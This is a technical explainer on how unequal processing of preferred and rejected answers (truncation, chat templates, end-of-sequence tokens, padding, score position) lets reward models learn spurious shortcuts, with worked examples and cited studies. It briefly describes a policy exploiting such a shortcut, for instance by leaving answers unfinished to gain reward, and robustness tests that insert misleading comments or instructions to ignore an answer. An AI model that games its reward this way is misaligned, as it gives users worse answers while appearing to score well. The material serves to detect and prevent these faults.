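# Unequal input processing in reward-model training: truncation, chat templates, end-of-sequence tokens and answer length

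## How a reward model learns from pairs, and how unequal processing becomes a signal

A reward model is a language model with an added output that gives a prompt and an answer one number, the score. Developers collect pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better, and train the reward model on them. They then use its scores to train a second language model, the policy, to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes these as the second and third of three steps, after first training the policy to follow users' questions. The policy is therefore also trained towards answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

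A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks which answer an annotator preferred. The annotator read the answers as ordinary text, but the model receives tokens, which are numbered pieces of text (words, parts of words, punctuation) and special markers that carry no ordinary text. Software converts each pair into two inputs, or branches, one containing the prompt and the preferred answer and the other containing the prompt and the rejected answer. If the software processes the two branches differently, the model can learn that difference instead of the quality the annotator judged.

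### From raw text to a score

A chat template first joins the prompt and the answer into one string, with markers that show who is speaking. A tokeniser splits the string into tokens. The software adds an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which marks the answer as finished. If the result exceeds a length limit, the software cuts it or discards the pair. It then pads the shorter sequences in a batch with filler tokens so that all have equal length. The model processes the sequence, and a small added layer turns the model's internal state at one position, usually the last non-padding token, into the score.

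Programs differ in the order and detail of these steps. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) documents the whole process in a reproduction of an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The prompt template lists the forum, the title and the post, and ends with "TL;DR:". If the prompt is longer than 512 tokens, the software removes the last paragraph of the post, which in one example shortens the prompt from 519 tokens to 449. It then adds a summary and an EOS token, pads on the right with a token reserved for padding, and reads the score at the EOS token. Because the software shortens the prompt before adding a summary, both summaries in a pair follow the same prompt.

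TRL, a widely used open-source training library, works differently. According to Hugging Face's documentation page for the library, *Reward Modeling*, TRL applies the chat template to conversations automatically, joins prompt and answer before tokenising them, and by default drops a pair if the prompt plus either answer is longer than 1,024 tokens. A long answer can therefore exclude its pair from training.

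### The loss and its gradient

Reward models usually learn through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each item a hidden positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ allows the score $r$ to take any value, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

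$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, let the margin be the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score:

$$m = r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is

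$$L = -\log \sigma(m).$$

A margin of 0 gives a loss of about 0.69. A margin of 2 brings it down to 0.13, while a margin of −2, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, costs 2.13. Training adjusts the parameters against the gradient of this loss, which is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\bigl(1 - \sigma(m)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x, y_c) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x, y_r)\bigr].$$

The factor $1 - \sigma(m)$ scales the size of the update. It is 0.5 when the model scores both answers equally, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly change it most. The bracket contains only the difference between the branches and sets the direction of the update.

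This is easiest to see when the score is a weighted sum of features, $r = w^\top \phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ might count correct statements, polite phrases or tokens. The bracket then reduces to $\phi(x, y_c) - \phi(x, y_r)$, and training becomes logistic regression on feature differences. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives the same form for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies this kind of loss to the policy itself and needs no separate reward model.

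### What cancels, and what cancellation cannot repair

Suppose the score splits into a part $a(x)$ that is equal in both branches and a part $q(x, y)$ that depends on the answer. The margin is then

$$m = [a(x) + q(x, y_c)] - [a(x) + q(x, y_r)] = q(x, y_c) - q(x, y_r).$$

The shared part of the two scores drops out of the loss and the gradient, however large it is. Lambert writes, "Only differences in scores matter." The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the zero level of such a reward is arbitrary for each prompt. If the software puts the same stray marker in front of both branches, and the marker raises both scores by 3, training neither reinforces nor corrects that increase.

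A contribution that differs between the branches stays in the margin. The loss does not distinguish features that annotators judged from features that the software produced, so giving weight to any difference that helps predict the label lowers the loss. Such a feature is usually called a shortcut. *DynaCF* (2026) describes shortcut learning as reliance on correlations predictive in the training data but misaligned with the intended task, and lists response length, formatting patterns and template-like expressions among the typical cases in reward models.

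The effect of a shared element cancels fully only if it adds the same amount to both scores, which need not happen in a neural network. A stray marker may change how the model processes the text after it. Because that text differs between the branches, the marker may shift the two scores by different amounts, and then only part of its effect cancels.

Equal treatment can also destroy information in both branches. In a constructed example, the software drops the prompt from both. One prompt asked for a single sentence and another for a detailed explanation, and each was paired with the same two answers, one short and one long. Annotators preferred the short answer for the first prompt and the long one for the second. With the prompts in place, a model can fit both labels. Without them, it receives the same two strings twice with opposite labels, and the combined loss $-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)$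 is lowest at $m = 0$, where the model scores the two answers equally and the loss is 0.69 per pair. There is no shortcut to learn, but the pairs teach the model nothing about following the prompt.

### A constructed example: the weight of a truncated branch

The size of the effect can be calculated from counts. In an invented example, 1,500 of 10,000 preference pairs have exactly one truncated branch. The truncated branch contains the preferred answer in 1,050 of these pairs and the rejected answer in the other 450. In the remaining 8,500 pairs, the software truncated both branches or neither.

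Let a feature $t$ equal 1 for a truncated branch and 0 otherwise, and let it enter the score with weight $w$. The model has no such flag among its inputs, but it has traces from which to work the flag out: a sentence that breaks off, a missing EOS token. Assume that nothing else separates the two answers in the 1,500 pairs. The margin is then $+w$ where the preferred branch is truncated and $-w$ where the rejected branch is. In the other 8,500 pairs the feature cancels. The part of the loss that depends on $w$ is

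$$L(w) = -1050 \log \sigma(w) - 450 \log \sigma(-w).$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$-1050\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(w)\bigr) + 450\,\sigma(w) = 0, \qquad \sigma(w) = \frac{1050}{1500} = 0.7,$$

$$w = \log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

The model therefore gives a truncated answer a 70% chance of being preferred over an otherwise equal complete one. This bonus of 0.85 is large enough to reverse real judgements. If annotators would choose a complete answer over a truncated rival 65% of the time, the complete answer's advantage in score is $\log(0.65/0.35)$, about 0.62. Subtracting the bonus leaves −0.23, so the model gives the complete answer a 44% chance of being preferred.

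The training curve barely changes. The average loss over all 10,000 pairs falls by about 0.012. Accuracy on the 1,500 affected pairs rises from 50% to 70%, which raises overall accuracy by three percentage points. A developer who noticed this gain would probably welcome it.

Ten times as many pairs in the same proportions would still give a weight of 0.7. Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this result for DPO with log-linear policies, whose preferences come from a weighted sum of fixed features. They approximate the loss for small margins and find that a feature spread unevenly between preferred and rejected answers generally gets a non-zero weight, even with unlimited data. For the counts above, their approximation gives $2 \times 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.8$, close to the exact value. They also describe correlation leakage, in which an evenly spread feature can gain weight because it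 correlates with differences in real quality.

The result in the example depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else separates the pairs. At the other extreme, if the score already contained everything that drove the annotators' choices, and those choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the best weight for truncation would be zero however lopsided the counts, as in ordinary logistic regression. Real reward models fall somewhere between. Lambert notes that developers usually pass through the preference data only once, so training may end before the weight settles, but it pushes the weight in the same direction from the first update.

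Experiments with planted features support this. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a plain-language account of the theorem by the researchers who proved it, describes a small language model trained to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the better choice, but in the training data irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size were almost perfectly correlated with it. The trained model chose correctly in 92% of cases while the correlation held, 74% once the researchers removed it and 64% once they reversed it. For a small neural network, accuracy under reversal stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

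Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a processing fault in *Selective Tie Learning*. They inserted different numbers of one emoji into the safe and unsafe answers of each pair, usually more into the safe one, which was always the preferred answer. To counter the resulting bias, they added pairs of equally good answers that differed only in the emojis. When they then reversed the pattern, a model trained with 500 randomly chosen pairs of this kind identified the safe answer in only 59.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% when the 500 pairs were better chosen. These experiments used DPO and planted far stronger correlations than a length limit is likely to produce. They support the mechanism, but they do not measure how much weight a working reward model puts on whether an answer was truncated.

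*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that when many preferred answers share a feature, a Bradley–Terry model may raise that feature's weight even where the feature is irrelevant. In the constructed example, 15% of the pairs set the weight, but the model applies it to every answer the policy writes, so a policy could gain the 0.85 by leaving its answers unfinished.

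### Three sources of asymmetry

Sometimes the code handles the preferred and rejected branches differently. A dataset may store preferred answers as lists of messages and rejected answers as plain strings, so that only the preferred branch passes through the chat template. Separate functions may also prepare the two branches, and a later edit may change only one of them. Such a fault can match the preference label perfectly. If every preferred branch ends in an EOS token and no rejected branch does, the loss from that feature alone, with weight $w$, is $-\log\sigma(w)$, which keeps falling as $w$ grows and has no minimum. The model can approach 100% accuracy without learning anything about the answers. Held-out pairs will not reveal the fault if they went through the same code.

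The same rule can also affect the two branches differently when their lengths differ. Suppose a prompt has 700 tokens, the preferred answer 400 and the rejected answer 200, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Excluding special tokens, the preferred branch has 1,100 tokens and the rejected branch has 900. Truncation removes 76 tokens from the preferred branch and none from the rejected one, and padding then adds 124 tokens to the rejected branch only.

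The same code can affect the two answers in a pair differently when a rule's effect depends on length. If annotators tended to prefer longer answers, the rule's effect is also related to the label, even though the code never uses the label. A reviewer can find this asymmetry only by counting how many preferred and how many rejected answers the rule changed, because the code for the two branches is the same. How much harm a rule can do depends on the data. In the summarisation pairs of Huang and colleagues, the median preferred answer has 32 tokens and the median rejected answer 30, so a length rule would treat the two answers in most pairs nearly alike, although the longest answers run to 169 tokens.

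The third source lies outside the processing code. Answers often come from different writers or models with their own formatting habits, and those habits remain even when the code processes every answer correctly and in the same way. The training data of Huang and colleagues compare summaries from 47 pairings of policies. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, built sets of pairs in which one answer came from Google's Gemma 2 and the other from a Mistral model. When a reward model chose the better answer in each pair, roughly 70% of the preferred answers came from Gemma and 70% of the rejected ones from Mistral. The truncation example had the same odds, but here they hold across the whole dataset. A reward model trained on these pairs could assign up to the same 0.85 to any feature that revealed the source, such as opening with a heading, if nothing else separated the answers.

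Huang and Goyal also tested a version in which the Gemma answer always counted as preferred. The two sources differed consistently in style, with more emojis on the preferred side, and these differences appeared in the output of models trained on the pairs with DPO. The win rate of one such model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, fell from 15.3% to 8.2% on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges answers against those of a fixed reference model. With pairs sampled from Llama itself, the win rate rose to 25.7%. Style alone cannot explain the fall, because always preferring one source also mislabels every pair in which the other source gave the better answer. The same model also improved on another test, Arena-Hard.

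### Length that annotators saw and length that software made

The constructed pair of 400 and 200 tokens contains two differences that are easy to confuse. The annotator saw a complete answer twice as long as the other. The longer answer may have held more useful detail or only looked more thorough, but either way the label is based on text that included the extra 200 tokens. The reward model receives the longer answer cut to 324 tokens, so it stops in mid-argument and, if the software added the EOS token before cutting, lacks that token too. The label can't reflect the broken ending, because no annotator saw it.

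If the software introduced a difference, developers can remove it by changing the software, without collecting new judgements, because the labels already refer to the complete text. A length difference that annotators saw remains after any change to the code, because it is part of the answers. To correct for it, developers have to decide how much of the preference for longer answers to keep, which requires a view of what the annotators were responding to.

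Truncation and answer length tend to go together in the data, since long answers are more likely to exceed the limit. The 1,050 preferred branches in the truncation example might have won because annotators liked longer answers. A positive weight on truncation would then reflect a preference for length that the model had learned indirectly. If developers raised the limit so that nothing was cut, the model would still learn this preference, but from length itself.

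## Formatting both conversations with the same chat template

The chat template is the first processing step that can make the two branches differ. Developers usually store it with the tokeniser as a short program. The template formats each branch of a preference pair separately, and the two results should differ only in the answer.

### One exchange as messages, as a string and as tokens

Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide for users of the TRL library, contains a preference pair short enough to follow token by token. The prompt is "What color is the sky?", the preferred answer is "It is blue." and the rejected answer is "It is green." In message form, the preferred conversation is a list of two entries, each with a role ("user" or "assistant") and a content field that holds the text.

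The slides for Lambert's book, RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, show the code of a typical template. It first writes a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which marks the start of the input. For each message it then writes a marker that opens a turn, the role, a newline, the content without surrounding whitespace, a marker that closes the turn, and another newline. If we simplify and count every word, punctuation mark, newline and marker as one token, the preferred branch has 21:

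| Position | Tokens | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BOS token | template |
| 2–4 | opening marker, "user", newline | template |
| 5–10 | What, color, is, the, sky, ? | dataset |
| 11–12 | closing marker, newline | template |
| 13–15 | opening marker, "assistant", newline | template |
| 16–19 | It, is, blue, . | dataset |
| 20–21 | closing marker, newline | template |

The rejected branch also has 21 tokens and differs only at position 18, where "green" replaces "blue". Of the 21 tokens, 11 come from the template, so a formatting fault can easily outweigh the single word the annotator judged. If two branches differ before the answer begins, the cause is the processing or the stored prompts.

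### Storing the prompt once or twice

A dataset can store the prompt in its own field, separate from the two answers. Hugging Face calls this an explicit prompt. With an implicit prompt, the dataset has only two fields, each containing a whole conversation, including the prompt. In one guide, Hugging Face recommends explicit prompts "whenever possible" but implicit prompts for TRL's reward-model trainer, which accepts both. An older edition of the *TRL documentation* listed only the implicit layout for that trainer.

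Two stored copies of a prompt can become different. A script that corrects a typo, removes a name or drops an old turn may change one copy and miss the other. The method of generating answers can also introduce a difference. In *Just Say What You Want* (2024), a model writes both answers to an instruction. The instruction begins with a request for a "top-notch response" that merits 10 out of 10 when the model writes the preferred answer, and for a merely good response with a different score when it writes the rejected one. If a pipeline saved each answer with the instruction that produced it, a reward model could fit the preference labels from the phrase "top-notch" alone.

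With an explicit prompt, the software copies one stored prompt into both conversations. Developers who have the implicit layout can convert it with a TRL function that extracts the shared prompt. Hugging Face advises converting before applying the template, and the sky example shows why. The two formatted strings are identical through the words "It is", so a program that took the longest shared beginning as the prompt would leave answers starting with "blue" and "green". If it compares whole messages instead, the shared part ends with the user's question. This comparison also reveals when the two prompts differ, because a user message then remains in the answers.

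### Formatting faults and how to recognise them

The most drastic fault is to apply the template to only one branch. Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* describes a function that checks whether a data entry is conversational, returning true for a list of messages and false for a plain string. Code that runs such a check on each answer separately can produce this fault when a dataset mixes the two formats. In the sky example, one branch would have 21 tokens and the other 10. Printing both strings reveals the fault, since one begins with special markers and the other with the word "What".

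Differences in the system prompt, the block of instructions before the user's first message, are harder to notice because they may not appear in the dataset. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias in reward models, notes that tokenisers based on Llama 3.1 insert a default system block. A developer who uses such a template for one conversation and builds the other by hand will have the block in only one of them. In the output that Hugging Face prints for OpenAI's gpt-oss template, the system block also includes the current date. If a team formatted its preferred answers in August and its rejected answers in September, the date would distinguish the two groups. A system-prompt fault shows up as a first difference before the user's question.

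The BOS token appears twice when the template includes one and the tokeniser adds another. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that templates should already include all the special tokens a model needs and that extra ones often hurt performance. Developers can prevent the duplicate by setting `add_special_tokens=False` when tokenising, or by formatting and tokenising in a single call, which Hugging Face considers safer. Because the tokeniser adds the duplicate after the text is formatted, it is visible only in the token IDs, where the first two are the same.

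Reward-model developers have handled the BOS token in incompatible ways. Skywork AI removed it from the chat templates of two of its reward models and tells users not to rely on the template for it. Hugging Face advises users to stop the tokeniser from adding special tokens. Either fix works alone, but a user who applies both gets no BOS token. The example code in *Skywork Reward V2*, the instructions for a later series, deletes any BOS token from the start of each formatted string and lets the tokeniser add it back. The code repeats the deletion for each of the two conversations, so a later edit to one copy could leave just one conversation with two BOS tokens. The token can also be missing because the template never adds it. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that its version of ChatML, a popular template, adds neither a BOS nor an EOS token.

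Stray whitespace often comes from the way datasets store text. Hugging Face's plain-text examples store an answer as " blue." with a leading space so that it joins correctly to "The sky is". In a chat message, that space would follow the newline that begins the assistant's turn. The template in the lecture slides removes it, while Hugging Face's version of ChatML keeps it. Both templates write a newline after the closing marker. If other code strips trailing whitespace from only one conversation, that conversation ends in the closing marker and the other in a newline. This difference matters more than most whitespace differences because reward models usually read the score at the last token. Ordinary printing hides these characters, so a reviewer has to display them explicitly or compare the last few token IDs.

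A chat template can also add an assistant marker with nothing after it. Software adds this open marker when the model is about to reply because, as Hugging Face explains, the model might otherwise continue the user's message instead of answering. A finished answer doesn't need it. If the setting that adds the marker stays on for one branch, the sky example grows from 21 tokens to 24 and ends with an empty assistant turn. The opposite error can occur with explicit prompts. In one of Hugging Face's examples, TRL ends a user message with the open marker when formatting it as a prompt, but with an end-of-text token when formatting it as a complete text. If software appends an answer to the complete-text version, the answer comes after the end-of-text token. A reviewer can look for an assistant marker with nothing after it, or an end-of-text token before the answer.

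When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the chat template can drop that reasoning from one branch. The gpt-oss template takes the reasoning from a field named "thinking" and the final answer from "content", and gives each its own marker. A template reads only the fields specified in its code. If the preferred answers store their reasoning under "thinking" and the rejected answers store theirs under another name, the template omits the rejected answers' reasoning without warning. The rejected branch then has no reasoning marker and may be hundreds of tokens shorter than the stored text, which also creates a length difference between the branches. Removing the reasoning from both branches is legitimate, particularly if the annotators never saw it.

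Finally, identical text can produce different tokens if one part of the code tokenises the prompt and answer separately and another joins them first. Many tokenisers have a single token for two consecutive newlines. If the template's last character before the answer is a newline and the answer begins with another, the tokeniser may merge them when the software joins the texts first, as TRL does. Separate tokenisation keeps two single newlines. The text looks the same when printed, so the difference is visible only in the token IDs. It is perhaps most likely between training and later use, because a policy receives a tokenised prompt and adds its answer token by token, which amounts to tokenising the two separately.

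### How sensitive reward models are to small changes

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) measured how reward models react to changes that should not affect which of two answers ranks higher. The researchers altered the texts in RewardBench, a public collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, in 28 ways. They ran ten highly ranked models on the original and altered versions and counted how often each model preferred the better answer. Seven of the models give each answer a score, while the other three take both answers as input and pick the better one.

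For three of the scoring models, accuracy changed as follows. The starting values vary because most changes apply to only some of the pairs.

| Change | GRM, 8B | Skywork, 8B | Skywork, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt and both answers | 92% → 92% | 91% → 92% | 79% → 77% |
| Spaces around punctuation throughout | 90% → 88% | 92% → 91% | 85% → 82% |
| Better answer quoted in the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 92% → 58% | 91% → 82% | 79% → 64% |
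| Look-alike characters throughout | 90% → 51% | 90% → 59% | 83% → 63% |
| Comment "bad" after each line of code in both answers | 96% → 88% | 93% → 93% | 80% → 60% |
| Comment "bad" in the better code, "good" in the worse | 96% → 32% | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% |

Quotation marks and extra spaces had little effect, changing accuracy by at most four percentage points across all ten models, and the largest change was an increase. This is roughly the expected result when a change affects both answers equally, because the effects cancel.

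The comments are the closest match to a processing fault that affects only one answer. When both answers contained "bad", the smaller Skywork model's accuracy stayed at 93%. When the comments differed, it fell to 22%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison is less clear for the 27B model because it lost 20 points even when both answers had the same comment. The words "good" and "bad" also carry meaning, unlike a newline or a BOS token, so neutral markup would probably affect a finished model less.

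Two of the other changes show that making the same change to both answers does not guarantee that its effects cancel out. The look-alike characters come from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "e". A person sees the same text, but the tokeniser produces different tokens. Wu and colleagues made these substitutions in both answers, and the 8B GRM model's accuracy still fell almost to chance. Quoting the better answer in the prompt put identical text before both answers, yet the same model's accuracy fell by 34 points, presumably because the quotation relates differently to each answer.

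Wu and colleagues also found that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every better answer puts the result in a LaTeX box and every worse answer puts it under a heading. When they swapped these formats, the smaller Skywork model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, and its raw scores fell for the better answers and rose for the worse ones. Part of its apparent skill at judging mathematics therefore came from recognizing the box. A 20-billion-parameter model from another developer hardly changed.

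### How much training on paraphrases repairs

To make a reward model less sensitive, Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each answer in a training set and penalised differences between the two scores. Their model learned from numerical ratings instead of pairs. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ with rating $s$, and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, the loss was

$$\bigl(r(x,y) - s\bigr)^2 + \alpha\,\bigl(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\bigr)^2.$$

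The first term pulls the score towards the rating, and the second pulls the scores of the two wordings together. They set $\alpha$ to 10. Averaged over the changes in each category of the benchmark, accuracy on original and altered inputs was:

| Category | Standard training | With the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
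| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halved the loss in the two chat categories and reduced it by about a quarter in reasoning. It also helped with changes quite unlike paraphrases. Simply adding the paraphrases as extra training examples helped less. The loss in ordinary chat was then 12.2 points, compared with 15.3 for standard training and 7.9 with the penalty.

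The penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs in every category. In safety, the model with the penalty was also worse on the altered inputs, so its smaller drop in accuracy there reflects a lower starting point. Wu and colleagues suggest that the lack of safety examples in their training data explains this. When they used the model to select the best of 64 answers or to choose training examples for a policy, another language model judged the results better than those from the standard model in up to 59% of cases. The penalty is still no substitute for correct formatting, because it only makes a model less sensitive to wording, and a formatting fault that marks one branch in training adds a new cue for the model to learn.

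### A bias towards requested formats

*Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, ACL 2025) uses "template" to mean the kind of text a user requests, such as an advertisement, a poem or a technical article. The paper does not concern chat templates, role markers or special tokens.

The bias can develop even when the software processes both branches correctly. Suppose that every prompt asking for a technical article comes with two technical articles. Any bonus for that format cancels in the margin, so the model may score articles high and advertisements low without affecting the training loss. This causes harm later, when a policy answers a request for an advertisement with an article and receives the bonus.

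Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 prompts with responses in 20 formats and trained reward models on it. In one example, the prompt was a request for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. The ordinary reward model scored a technical article −3.01 and an advertisement −3.15, so it ranked the article higher.

Their remedy, Prompt Bias Calibration, adds a second output at the last token of the prompt. Its value $C$ learns to predict the average score of the answers to that prompt, through an extra loss term

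$$\eta\,\bigl[(r(x,y_c) - C)^2 + (r(x,y_r) - C)^2\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ sets its strength. During policy training, the developers use $r - C$ as the reward. With this method, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76. The subtraction alone cannot have changed their order. At the last token of the prompt the model has not yet read the answer, so $C$ is the same for both texts. The extra term must have changed the scores themselves during training.

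Calibration had mixed effects on other tests. It raised the score of a policy based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 29.53 to 31.61 on DROP, a reading test, but left its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, almost unchanged. It also lowered the reward model's own test score for ordinary chat from 89.66 to 73.97. A version that also corrects for answer length had chat scores between 85.94 and 90.50, depending on its settings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their added constraints can lower a reward model's accuracy, and that they have no proof that it will correctly rank answers in unrequested formats.

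### What nobody has measured

Neither study altered chat markup. Wu and colleagues mostly tested already trained reward models on texts with changed wording or characters, and their training experiment used paraphrased answers. Wang and colleagues varied the formats that users requested. No published experiment appears to train a reward model with a different chat template on each branch. It is therefore unknown how much weight such a model would give to the markup and how much it would still learn about quality. In theory, the effect should be large if the fault coincides with the preference label, as when only preferred answers have an EOS token.

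### One function for both branches and for the policy's answers

Developers can prevent most of these faults with a single formatting function. It takes the prompt, as a list of messages, and one answer, and returns token IDs. The training code calls it once for the preferred answer and once for the rejected one. Inside the function, developers fix the template version, the system message and any date, and choose what happens to reasoning text. They also turn off the generation prompt, the marker that opens a new assistant answer, and format and tokenise in one call.

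The code that scores the policy's answers should call the same function. The policy trains on raw scores, and Wu and colleagues found that some changes shifted these drastically while hardly affecting accuracy. If the policy has its own template or tokeniser, the scoring code must first decode the answer to plain text and remove the policy's markers. Appending the policy's tokens directly to the prompt would bring back the mismatch between separate and joint tokenisation.

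A shared function can still make the same mistake in both branches, such as leaving out the BOS token. Developers who use a released reward model can catch this by comparing the function's output, token by token, with that of the model's published example code. For each training pair, the code can also check that both branches have the expected number of BOS tokens, the same tokens before the answer and the same tokens after it. The comparison before the answer should stop at the last special marker, because an answer that begins with a newline may legitimately change the token just after that marker.

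## Ending each answer and reading the score at the right token

A formatted branch normally ends with the answer's last words and an EOS token. The reward model computes a number at every token of the branch, and the software keeps only one as the score. The token that number comes from is the scoring position. The software finds this position separately in each branch, and the two scores are comparable only if both come from the same kind of token.

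### How software finds the scoring position

Once padding has made the rows of a batch equally long, the software has to work out where each answer ends. Take a branch of six tokens, the last of them EOS, in a row with eight places. Padding on the right fills places 7 and 8, while padding on the left fills places 1 and 2. Programs have used three rules to find the EOS token:

| Rule | Padding on the right | Padding on the left |
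|---|---|---|
| Find the first padding token and step back one place | Place 6, the EOS token | Place 8, the EOS token, by accident |
| Count the tokens that are not padding and go to that place | Place 6, the EOS token | Place 6, the branch's fourth token |
| Take the rightmost token that is not padding | Place 6, the EOS token | Place 8, the EOS token |

The accident happens because Python numbers positions from 0, so one step back from the first position is −1, which Python treats as the last position.

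Huang and colleagues use the first-padding rule on training pairs padded on the right, and take the last token if a row has no padding. Transformers, the model library that TRL builds on, uses the rightmost rule. Its code (Hugging Face, 2025) multiplies each position number by 1 for an ordinary token and by 0 for padding, then picks the position with the largest result. It identifies padding only by the token ID in the model's configuration. If the tokeniser pads with a different token, the code treats the padding as ordinary text and takes the score from the last position in the row. That position may hold the EOS token in the longer branch, but it holds padding in the shorter one. If the configuration names no padding token, the code can process only one sequence at a time.

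The counting rule is dangerous because it fails without an error message. Hugging Face revised the calculation for its classification models in *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models*, but BioGPT's code kept the counting rule. Sun replaced it in *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* and described the earlier results under left padding as "silently wrong".

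The size of the error depends on the difference in length. Take again the pair with a 700-token prompt, a preferred answer of 400 tokens and a rejected answer of 200, this time without a length limit. Left padding adds 200 tokens to the rejected branch and none to the preferred one. The counting rule then selects the last token of the preferred branch, but in the rejected branch it selects a token 200 positions too early. That is the last token of the prompt, so the rejected answer has no effect on its score.

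When the software handles padding correctly, the side it is on hardly affects the score. For their largest reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues found an average difference of about 0.0005 between scores under left and right padding. They need both layouts because training pairs have padding on the right, while prompts of unequal length need it on the left so that the policy can continue from the right-hand end. A row with a policy's answer can therefore have padding at both ends, and the first-padding rule would no longer reach the EOS token even by accident.

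A script by vwxyzjn, the GitHub account that hosts Huang and colleagues' code, solves this by starting the search after a given number of tokens. That number is 0 for training pairs and the length of the padded prompt for a policy's answers. The script scores the same four summaries in both layouts and two of them again in a smaller batch, so a developer can see whether the scores agree. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a similar check that uses five identical copies of one input in a batch.

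### Why training covers only the scoring position

Let $h_t$ be the model's internal state at token $t$ and $v$ the weights of the added layer. The number at that token is $s_t = v^\top h_t$. If $T$ is the scoring position, the score is $r_\theta(x, y) = s_T$, and the Bradley–Terry loss contains no other number from the branch. For the preferred branch, the derivatives of the loss with respect to these numbers are

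$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_T} = -\bigl(1 - \sigma(m)\bigr), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t} = 0 \quad \text{for } t \neq T.$$

The first derivative has the opposite sign for the rejected branch. Earlier tokens still affect the score, because the state at $T$ depends on everything before it, and training changes how the model processes them. But the loss does not include the values the model outputs at those earlier tokens.

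Huang and colleagues print these by-products for one summary, which a policy with 1 billion parameters wrote and a reward model of the same size scored. At the first six tokens the numbers lie between −7.04 and −4.47. The last five are:

| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Only the 0.65 at the EOS token is the score, so the rise from −4.63 does not mean that the summary improved over its last few words. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern for all their policies and reward models, where the numbers before the EOS token were almost always negative.

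In this example, reading the score one token too early would lower it by 0.41, and reading it two tokens too early would lower it by 2.48. If this happened to only one of two identical answers, the model would give that answer a 40% chance of being preferred in the first case and 8% in the second. One summary isn't enough to establish the typical size of such an error, but these are large shifts for a fault that doesn't change the answer's wording.

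The token at the scoring position does not have to be the base model's own EOS token. Huang and colleagues suspect that any special token would work if it always ends the answer. They also cite a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that OpenAI's newer systems read the reward at a token reserved for that purpose.

### A missing EOS token

If the software omits the EOS token from both branches, the scoring position falls on the last word or punctuation mark of each answer. Training can still work because both branches end the same way, but the model loses the marker that separates a finished answer from an interrupted one. For example, "It is blue" could be a complete answer without a full stop or the beginning of a longer sentence, and the input would be the same in both cases.

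The more serious problem arises when the reward model scores a policy's answers. A policy stops by producing an EOS token, so its answers have one unless other code removes it. The scoring position then moves to that token, where the reward model has never learned to produce a score. The reverse mismatch, with EOS tokens in training but not in later use, causes the kind of shift in the example from Huang and colleagues.

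Two different tokens can also serve as the EOS token. A base model usually has an end-of-text token, while a chat model often stops at the marker that closes a turn in its template, as in the example in the RLHF Book lecture. If a loader appends the end-of-text token to training answers but the policy ends its answers with the closing marker, both sets of answers look complete when printed, even though the reward model scores them at different tokens.

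If only one answer in a pair has an EOS token, the effect depends on which answers lack it. If the token is always missing from the chosen answers, or always from the rejected ones, the model has a perfect shortcut, as the first section showed. If it is missing at random, it doesn't predict the label but still adds noise to the margins, because some pairs compare a score at an EOS token with a score at an ordinary word. The most common case in practice is probably in between, such as when a team collects answers from two models and saves the EOS token with only one model's output. The missing token then identifies the source, and the reward model learns to favour whichever source annotators preferred more often.

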